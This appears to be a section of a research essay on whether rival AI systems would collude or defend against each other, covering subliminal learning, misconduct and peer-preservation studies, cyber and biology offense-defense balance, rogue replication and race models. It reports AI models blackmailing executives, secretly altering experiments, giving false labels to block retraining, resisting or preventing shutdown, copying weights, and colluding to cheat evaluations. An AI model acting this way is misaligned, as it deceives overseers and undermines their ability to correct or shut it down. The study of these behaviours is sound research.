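Distillation is a more direct connection between models. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a preference to another model through unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They removed any output that contained more than numbers and trained a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The student then often named cats as its favorite animal.

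Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student started from the same weights, but not when their starting weights were unrelated. They explained this by showing mathematically that, under certain conditions, imitating the teacher's outputs moves a student's weights towards the teacher's if both started from the same weights.

A common origin turns out not to be strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of students and counted how many favored the teacher's animal more than every student in a control group did:

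| Teacher and student | Students above the whole control group | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect is therefore much weaker between models without a common origin, and in other experiments on such models it didn't appear at all. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried and failed to transfer three animal preferences between an OLMo model and a Qwen model in either direction.

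Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is within one model. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on, and that it usually faded when the student's instructions differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues found the effect after training all the weights, though in a much smaller model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports a strong effect in Qwen, a weaker one in Gemma and almost none in Ministral.

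A model distilled from a rival company's model probably won't pick up hidden preferences from lists of numbers, because the two models usually have different starting weights. Other kinds of data may transmit more, and Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose, even after filtering. In their own experiments, a common origin gave no consistent advantage when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. A rival's written answers don't include those probabilities, but anyone can calculate them for an open-weight model.

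The original condition, that both models start from the same weights, is easy to meet inside one company, where a new version may share its starting weights with the model that writes its training data. A model built from stolen weights would also meet it, as with Deep-1 and Agent-4 in the scenario about three near-equal companies. So far, the evidence on transfer between unrelated models mostly concerns harmless preferences for animals, trees and colors, and it doesn't show that a plan to deceive people would spread the same way.

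### Misconduct tests on rival models

Experiments that give models an opportunity to misbehave bear more directly on models' aims. The best-known example, *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), reports results for 16 models from several developers. In one scenario, a model that handles a company's email learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Other scenarios gave models a chance to leak company secrets or let someone die.

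These results are weaker evidence than they first appear that models from different developers share misaligned aims, because the situations were fictional and the researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals. Google DeepMind found in March 2026 that such behavior came largely from prompts that stressed how important the goal was, and that the risk fell to almost nothing without that emphasis (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Fortune). *From 8B to Frontier*, which reran the blackmail scenario on 22 models, describes a small model whose blackmail rate rose from 18% to 68% when its instructions were more permissive. The high rates may therefore reflect a shared sensitivity to certain instructions more than a desire to survive.

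Newer models do much better on the original scenarios. Anthropic cut its models' rate of misconduct to zero by training them on conversations in which they advise people about ethical dilemmas. The Jerusalem Post reported that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onward no longer blackmailed anyone in the company's tests. In a replication for *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), every model refused to leak secrets to a competitor. The paper suggests that researchers need harder, less public scenarios because developers may have prepared their models for the published ones.

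Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, wrote new scenarios and tested 14 models from six developers. In one, an AI company's research agent objects to an experiment but has to run it anyway. In another, the founder of a failing company wants help with hiding a suspicious payment from investors. In a third, a model has to label another model's behavior, knowing that the label will influence future training. The rates for five of the models show how differently they behave:

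| Model | Secretly altered the experiment | Falsified records of the payment | Gave a false label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 runs | 6 of 20 | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 12% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 14% |

These differences count against the idea that a single common cause determines whether models misbehave. A model that is unreliable in one situation can be trustworthy in another where its rival isn't, so checking models against each other should catch some misconduct. But 20 runs are too few to rank models, and Lynch and colleagues found the scenarios by searching for failures in particular models, so a low rate may only mean that nobody searched for scenarios in which that model fails. Gemini also wrote in 12 of the 20 experiment runs that it might be in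 a test.

The three tests also measure different things. A model that falsifies records is obeying a dishonest user, which is little evidence of its own aims. A model that secretly changes an experiment is acting on its own judgment against its instructions, which is more worrying where takeover is concerned. Only two of the 12 models in that scenario did this. Openly overriding the team was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6 did it in 13 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 in 10, DeepSeek V4 in 8 and GPT-5.5 in 7. Models from several developers therefore seem willing to act on moral objections, but far fewer conceal it.

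The labeling test shows how models that share an aim can have the same effect as models that conspire. The labelers read transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused, for ethical reasons, to follow an instruction, such as one to help with mass surveillance. They only had to say whether it had followed the instruction. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time when the researchers said that the correct label would be used to train future models out of such refusals, but 3% of the time when they said that the wrong label would have that effect.

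The labeler apparently valued the same behavior as the model it was judging, so the two needed no agreement or communication. Stricter definitions and an option to decline each reduced the problem. With that option and the original definition, Claude models still gave a false label in 4% to 27% of cases. Models from other companies did so less often, but this doesn't show that they are more honest, because all the refusals came from a Claude model and concerned values that Claude models may hold especially strongly.

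### Protecting another model from shutdown

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the University of California, tests whether a model will protect another AI without being asked. In the experiments, a model evaluates another AI agent or manages the files that contain that agent's weights. If the model does the job properly, the other agent is shut down. The only background the model gets is how well the two have worked together, for example from a company document.

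All eight models protected the other agent in some runs. They gave it better marks than it deserved, prevented its shutdown or copied its weights. Kahn reported that in 99.7% of trials Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown of an agent it had worked well with, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly, calling the shutdown unethical and refusing to take part. Models protected uncooperative agents too, though less often. The presence of another agent also made most of the models more protective of themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of runs when it had a peer and 1% when it was alone.

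Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that her team didn't know why the models did this. The prompts hadn't stressed the importance of any goal, so Google DeepMind's explanation for the earlier blackmail results doesn't obviously apply. The paper's possible explanations include role-playing, imitation of patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm and a real motive to preserve other models. The experiments take place at a fictional company called OpenBrain, which is also the name of the leading company in *AI 2027*. A model that recognizes the name might play along with the story.

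*Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated the main experiments with five of the models. The results mostly went in the same direction as the originals, but their size was less consistent. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original rates, while Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup, so Google may have altered the model between runs.

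The replication also tested whether models favor other AIs, by replacing the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad evaluation and keeping everything else the same. Across four models, how strongly they protected the human and the AI did not differ significantly. This makes loyalty among AIs an unlikely explanation, and the models seem reluctant to harm any colleague, human or AI.

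The behavior is still dangerous for anyone who relies on AI to supervise AI, because a model that won't report a colleague is a bad supervisor even if it would do the same for a person. The models' written reasoning often acknowledged that they were breaking the rules. In 99% of the cases in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its reasoning both acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and justified its choice. But sparing a colleague is very different from joining a plan against humanity, and a model that protects human employees might also refuse to take part in such a plan.

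### Cooperating with copies and lookalikes

A game makes it easier to test whether models treat copies of themselves differently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round after telling them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%.

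When no similarity was stated, eight of the nine models almost always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, chose more or less at random. As the stated similarity rose, six models switched from always defecting to always cooperating, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80% similarity. GPT-5.4 mini defected every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of games at 80% similarity, but stopped cooperating above that.

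Many of the models treated the similarity score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3 points each and mutual defection 1 point each, while a lone defector gets 5 points and the other player nothing. If the chance of the same choice is *p*, then

value of cooperating = 3p
value of defecting = p + 5(1 − p)

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff once *p*, the probability that both players make the same choice, exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoff and seldom the welfare of both players. So they cooperated because they expected a similar system to decide as they did, not because they were fond of similar systems. Copies of a misaligned model could coordinate this way without communicating.

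The same reasoning could lead models from rival companies to cooperate. Kundu and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment, in which cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other player to reason as it did, not on whether both were the same model. In their own study, models that read each other's reasoning usually judged each other very similar. Relying on such judgments would be easier than Yudkowsky's idea of verifying each other's code, but much less reliable, because a system could pretend to think like another in order to exploit it.

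The experiments also suggest that such cooperation is fragile. Gemini and Claude responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, and three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Models cooperated less when the researchers described the same information in terms of differences. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models from different providers behave differently when a game calls for cooperation.

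Larger groups found it much harder. Kundu and colleagues proved a limit on how much players who reason this way can lose by failing to cooperate. If each of *n* players thinks that any other would follow its change of strategy with probability *b*, the most that a player can fall short of the best common outcome is

(1 − b^(n−1)) × the difference between its best and worst possible payoffs

With *b* at 95%, two players fall short by at most 5% of that difference. For twenty players the limit is 62%, so even strong similarity guarantees little in a group that large. The formula gives the worst case, and a large group may do better. But while two closely related systems might cooperate without actual agreements, a group of many different systems would probably need them.

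The clearest case of AI agents working together against their instructions is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents completely from one another. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that about 90% of the agents active on their message board when the attack began took part in it. Of all the attackers, 95% ran the same internal OpenAI model and the other 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Because they all ran OpenAI models, we can't learn from the incident whether a GPT agent would have joined forces with a Claude agent.

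## Whether defenders with similar AI could stop an attacker

Even if rival AI systems fail independently and refuse to make deals with each other, the ones that side with people must still be able to stop the ones that don't. Equally capable attackers and defenders would still have different chances of success, because attacking and defending are different tasks. Researchers call this difference the offense-defense balance, which compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent or survive the attack.

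An attacker chooses the time and the target and may need only one opening, while defenders have to close all of them. But defenders can work openly. They can buy as many chips as they can afford, inspect and rebuild their own systems, and tell each other what they learn, whereas a misaligned system that is hiding from people has to get its computing power in secret. Defenders may also have more time to prepare, if they get a new capability before attackers do. How much earlier they need it depends on how long each job takes:

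lead needed = time to complete the defense − time to complete the attack

In a race where the defenders start first, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's condition means that if a defense takes two years and the attack takes a week, the defenders need a lead of almost two years. A model that is four months ahead is enough only if it also makes the defensive work much faster.

### How the balance changes as both sides improve

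In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that in cybersecurity, greater investment by both attackers and defenders tends to help the attacker when overall investment is low and the defender when it is high.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with the same probability *p*, independently of each other. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker gets in only if it finds one that the defender has missed:

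attacker's chance = 1 − [1 − p(1 − p)]^20

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker's chance of getting in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

The two sides are equally good at finding flaws in every row. When both are bad at it, most flaws stay hidden from everyone. As both improve, the attacker benefits first, because it finds several flaws and the defender still misses many of them. Once both find nearly every flaw, the attacker has almost none left to use.

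The result is very sensitive to how quickly people install fixes. If the defender finds 99% of the flaws but users install only nine out of ten fixes in time, the attacker's chance rises from 18% to 90%. But the two sides probably don't search independently. If they use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, so a defender who searches first leaves few for the attacker. Similarity between models therefore helps the defender here, although it also makes it harder to use one model to check another.

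*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe found wide variation among military technologies, and that some, such as missiles, probably favor attack. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result for cybersecurity matters in practice only if companies spend money on defense, which many don't do.

### Attacks with AI in 2026

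AI became much better at breaking into computer networks during 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations, the hardest of which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in without human help on every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test, so the results don't apply to the public versions.

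Models can also exploit the time between a software company publishing a fix and its users receiving it, because a published fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), a study by Epoch AI, tested this with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in August. The target was Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users, and the model built working attacks on all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. A victim only had to open a web page to let the attacker read files on their computer. Each attack cost about $1,000, and the model had at most 48 hours to build it, though its fastest attempt took 12.

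Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total, mostly on preparation. A similar sum spent on Google's Chrome browser produced no successful attack. They did not say whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall. Closed models can do the same kind of work faster. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to produce its first demonstration of an attack on a Windows flaw, and at most 5.7 hours for each of its eight complete attacks.

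Criminals and states have started to use such abilities. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers combined software made for authorized security testing with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models, which made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. But the NCSC had seen them exploit only familiar weaknesses, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Current tools are also easy to detect, although future ones may be stealthier.

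On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting governments, police and other critical organizations around the world since at least October. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) points out that the FBI gave no number of incidents and that people still choose the targets and supervise the tools. The warnings therefore do not show how AI systems would behave if they attacked on their own. A misaligned system would not need a person to choose its targets, but it could use the same neglected weaknesses.

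### Defense with AI in 2026

A model that finds flaws for attackers can find them for defenders too. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai reported finding 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects with GLM-5.3. Some were about 40 years old, according to *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (SC Media, 2026).

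Developers are also fixing more flaws. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in early November that the project behind Linux, an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*, 2026). This figure is hard to interpret because nobody knows whether Linux has few flaws left or developers have only begun to find the ones AI can find.

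Fixes protect only the people who install them. The NCSC found that even hackers linked to foreign states often got in through flaws that already had a fix. Companies have to test updates to avoid crashes, and many updates require them to take systems offline. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned of a "patch wave", a rush of updates after AI uncovers many old flaws in a short time. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) suggests that AI agents could eventually let organizations find and repair flaws in the software they use without waiting for its maker. This would remove one delay, but someone would still have to check that the repair doesn't break anything.

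Defenders could use mathematical proof instead of endlessly searching for flaws. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with Theorem. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs first, because nobody can prove that a faulty program is safe. Such proofs have taken people a great deal of work. Verifying seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years.

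A proof covers every input within its stated limits, including inputs that no tester would think of. Greater skill therefore doesn't help an attacker break a property that Claude has proved. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assumed something similar about every completed defense. But the guarantees are narrow. One is that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover other kinds of flaw, the rest of the software on the computer, or an employee who gives away a password.

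The NCSC expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage" because they own the systems, can monitor and change them, and decide what counts as normal behavior. But David Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because automated defenses are not yet reliable. Both could be right if attackers gain first and defenders later, as Garfinkel and Dafoe described.

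Controlling their own systems would help defenders much less against an AI that already works inside the company, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*.

### How much lead cybersecurity needs

Browser developers need only a short lead over attackers. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If users receive a fix seven days after it becomes public, and an attacker needs 12 to 48 hours from that point to exploit the flaw, the developers need a lead of five to six and a half days. They can get most of this time by keeping the fix private until it is ready to release.

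Slower organizations need much longer. In AISI's tests, open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, which AISI describes as "preparation time" for defenders who can use the best closed models. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview had about five months before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone. They found thousands of flaws in that time, but attacks still rose from September. The release of GLM-5.3 isn't the only possible cause, since some attackers used closed models. Still, the rise suggests that five months was too short for organizations that had neglected basic security for years. No source estimates how many months would have been enough.

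Defenders may face their next test by about the middle of 2027. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. If that gap holds, an open-weight model should by then be able to do what GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's hardest simulation.

### Biology is harder to defend

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Part of the reason is that making something harmful and making a remedy for it are different scientific problems. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* gives an example in which even a very good protein model doesn't make it easy to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. In such cases, the defenders' better AI may not make up for the attacker's easier task.

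The physical work also takes longer. A software company can send a fix to 200 million people in a day, but a vaccine maker has to test its product on people, manufacture every dose and get it to every patient. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and regulators authorized the first thoroughly tested vaccines about eleven months later. It took until around the end of 2021 for half the world's population to receive a full initial course. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut those eleven months to 100 days. Even in 100 days, one infection would become about a million if infections doubled every five days and nobody changed their behavior.

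A lead in AI helps defenders less against engineered diseases than in cybersecurity. Defenders can search their software for flaws before an attacker finds them, but they can't vaccinate everyone in advance against every disease that someone might design. Work on a specific vaccine begins only after doctors notice the disease, even if the defenders' models are far ahead. If the timing matched that of Covid-19, people would then go about a year without a vaccine, and many would go two. Better models can help design a vaccine faster, but design was already the quickest part of the process.

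Buterin's air filters and lamps would work against diseases that nobody has identified yet, so they can be installed before an outbreak. Defenders would need a head start long enough to equip the world's buildings, probably years, but the work doesn't depend on having the best AI and could begin now.

It is much less certain how many people could carry out a biological attack. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform experts with PhDs at answering biology questions and troubleshooting laboratory experiments, but people would still have to do the laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Half could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. About 5% of the people with AI completed the whole set, compared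 with about 7% of the others, which was not a significant difference.

The trial is good evidence that a chatbot in 2025 could not quickly turn a beginner into a competent virologist, but weaker evidence that AI gave no help at all. So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled the individual tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models tested are also more than a year old. A novice following instructions is also a poor stand-in for a misaligned system that could hire skilled people, deceive them about the purpose of their work, or control laboratory robots.

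### What open weights change

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, even if it turns out to be dangerous, and users can often easily remove the safeguards its developer trained into it.

Some open-weight models were released with few effective safeguards. The safety organization SaferAI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it tested, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3, delaying publication of the weights for two weeks and first giving access to selected security partners, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. It also trained the model to reject malicious tasks. But in tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past these safeguards between 64% and 100% of the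 time. Their employer, Anthropic, competes with Z.ai, but their result is consistent with Epoch AI's Firefox study, in which no provider of GLM-5.3 refused or blocked any of the work.

Withdrawing something helps little once people have copied it, as ordinary software shows. The hacking tool at the center of the FBI's warning disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8. ThreatRoundup notes that by late November a search of the public internet had found 8,427 installations of the tool, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some of the installations belonged to researchers.

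A developer can instead try to keep a dangerous skill out of the model. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. That was still far above its predecessor's 33%. Most of the skill apparently comes from general improvements in programming and reasoning. Someone with the weights could also train the model on the missing material. The method may work better in biology, where an attack depends more on specialized facts, but it would also make the model less useful to people working on treatments.

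Open weights help defenders. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai wants developers of open-source software and small security teams to have advanced tools too, arguing that access shouldn't be limited to the few organizations a closed developer selects. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient data to anyone, and the model's developer can't change it or take it away. Open-weight models also have low prices. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Defenders can test their own networks at those prices, though attackers pay the same.

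The legal scholar Peter Swire argued long before language models that publishing software's code tends to help defenders more than hackers, because flaws in the code are hard to keep secret and publicity prompts programmers to fix them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) contrasts this with military secrets such as the location of land mines, where an army has little to learn from outsiders. By this reasoning, releasing a model's weights seems defensible as long as the model's most dangerous skill is finding flaws that people can repair. The case for release is much weaker if the model could help someone make a disease, because people can't quickly fix their own vulnerability to it.

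### Whether rogue copies could sustain themselves

An open-weight model might also become an attacker without a human directing it. A copy that someone had released, deliberately or by accident, would have to earn money, pay for computers, start more copies and avoid being shut down. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR looked for a decisive barrier to this and found none. It thought that a sufficiently capable model could, for example, pay for its computers through fraud, and that authorities might struggle to find all of those computers. The models of 2024 were not capable enough to replicate in this way.

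AISI has tested some of the skills involved, such as obtaining computing power. The best models succeeded in about 5% of its tests in 2023 and about 60% in 2025, although AISI thought a real attempt would be unlikely to succeed. The open-weight models of December 2026 should do better than any model in those tests, since they are only months behind the best closed ones. So ability is becoming less of an obstacle, and the outcome depends more on what people do to stop the copies.

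If a group of rogue copies earned enough to double the number of computers it rents every three months, authorities would have to shut down more than half of those computers each quarter to make the group shrink. If they shut down only 40%, the group would still grow by a fifth each quarter and more than quadruple in two years. Finding the copies might also be hard if the model is open-weight, because they would look like any customer's legal software, whereas a copy of a closed model on an unknown server proves that someone has stolen it.

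Defenders still have the advantage of size. The strongest open-weight models need expensive data-center chips, and a group with 10,000 of these chips would have less than 1% of the computing power that OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. Its models would also be months behind the defenders' best. The group could do serious damage with fraud and cyberattacks, but to take over, it would have to grow enormously without anyone noticing or find a kind of attack that doesn't depend on size, of which a biological attack is again the most worrying.

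### Whether people would let AI defend them

Byrnes (2022) argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that powerful, well-behaved AI systems would fail to protect people in many scenarios ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence). One reason is that some attacks are easier to carry out than to defend against. Another is that people may not trust a well-behaved system enough to let it do what a good defense requires. A system that asks its owners for access to every important computer network looks very much like one preparing a takeover, so careful owners would refuse.

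The law also restricts what defending AI systems can do. According to *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an AI that does what its owners want has to stay within the law, because the owners are liable for its actions. It might therefore be unable to remove a hostile system from someone else's computers, while the hostile system can spread without regard for the law. Governments can loosen this restriction. In 2021, a US court allowed the FBI to remove hackers' software from hundreds of private servers without first asking the owners. But that order dealt with known software on a known list of servers, and a court order might come too late against an attacker that acts within hours.

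Byrnes doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would be enough. He thought only extreme measures might work, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, or relying on friendly systems that don't let people correct them. The second option gives up the safeguard that matters most if the system turns out not to be friendly. His pessimism is most convincing for biological attacks and less so for software, where defenders have already used AI under human control to find thousands of flaws and can undo many mistakes.

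Britain is trying a more limited form of automated defense. The government has set aside £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that will detect and block attacks inside organizations. Many security companies and open-source developers will build the agents, but if most of them use the same two or three models, many of the agents could miss the same attacks.

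## Whether competition makes developers take more risk

When developers move faster, people have less time to install defenses or check a new model's goals. A company that would like to slow down may not dare to when several rivals are only weeks behind, so the near-equality that keeps any one company from dominating could make all of them less careful.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a small mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

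score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score finishes first. That team's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill matters more when the maximum skill level, μ, is large. A skilled team then wins regardless of its precautions, whereas a weak team can win by dropping precautions when μ is small.

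Suppose *e* and μ both equal 1, and neither of two teams knows its own capability or the other's. Both start at safety level *s*, and one considers lowering its level by a small amount *d*. This raises its chance of finishing first by *d*, and finishing first is worth *s*, so it gains *d* × *s*. But it would have finished first half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to fail, so it loses *d* ÷ 2. The gain exceeds the loss whenever *s* is above one half, so both teams end up at one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. Neither team benefits, because each still finishes first half the time, as it would if both had stayed at full safety.

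For *n* teams, the same reasoning gives

safety level = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*), or 1 if the result is higher

More teams and more hostility therefore both raise the danger. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and μ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
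| 5 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

More teams lower the risk only if capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows just its own capability, as in the middle column of the last two rows. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

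Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader has to worry about the team just behind it. If the leader's capability is higher by a margin *m*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level *m* below the leader's. This isn't worth the extra risk as long as the leader's own safety level is no higher than *m* ÷ *e*. With *e* = 1 and a margin of 0.1, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 10% without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it.

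That case is uncomfortably close to the present one, because companies can read each other's test scores and the best scores are close together. Unreleased AI models make it harder for companies to tell where their rivals stand, which is mostly an advantage in this theoretical model. The percentages mean little, because they are calculated from round numbers and the teams in the model choose only once and can't make agreements.

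### If nobody can win everything

The model also assumes that the first team to finish gains everything and that the other teams' systems never matter. In 2026, companies that lose the top position still earn money, and they often get another chance at it within weeks. If that continues, a rival's success is only slightly worse than one's own, which corresponds to a low *e* in the model. With five teams, μ = 1 and full information, lowering *e* from 1 to 0.1 reduces the chance of disaster from 83% to 22%. The remaining danger comes from close finishes, in which the leader still takes fewer safety precautions to protect a tiny lead.

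If no developer wins decisively, each is under less pressure to hurry, but people are exposed to every developer's system, not just the winner's. More developers therefore have to make their systems safe, unless the safe systems can contain the unsafe ones. With five developers whose systems fail independently, each system would have to be 98% likely to be safe to keep the chance of any unsafe one at about 10%.

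Companies' behavior also depends more on what they believe about the prize than on whether they are right. A company that expects the first superintelligence to decide the race permanently will behave as in the original model, even if its lead would actually fade in a few months. How much risk developers take therefore depends partly on what they expect from AI that does AI research.

### How competition can make AI safer

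In the race model, safety only slows a team down, but real companies can also lose customers by being careless. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests that competition could reward safer systems, to the extent that customers want them and can tell which systems are safer.

Customers can often push developers to make models reliable in ordinary use. A business whose AI agent deletes its files will probably try another company's. But customers can't distinguish a model with acceptable aims from one that behaves well only until it has a better opportunity to pursue harmful ones, and they never use the internal models that do AI research. They also have little reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers, such as an engineered disease. The market therefore rewards developers for safety that customers notice in daily use, but not for preventing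 the most dangerous kind of misalignment, which customers can't see.

AI developers have a commercial reason to look for flaws in their rivals' safeguards, and they are harder to fool than customers. Anthropic had such a reason when its researchers tested the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Outsiders can repeat tests like these, which limits how much a developer can exaggerate a rival's flaws. Forethought notes that companies may also publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors, and everyone can then use that research.

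Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and considers it the reason Anthropic exists. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that many candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

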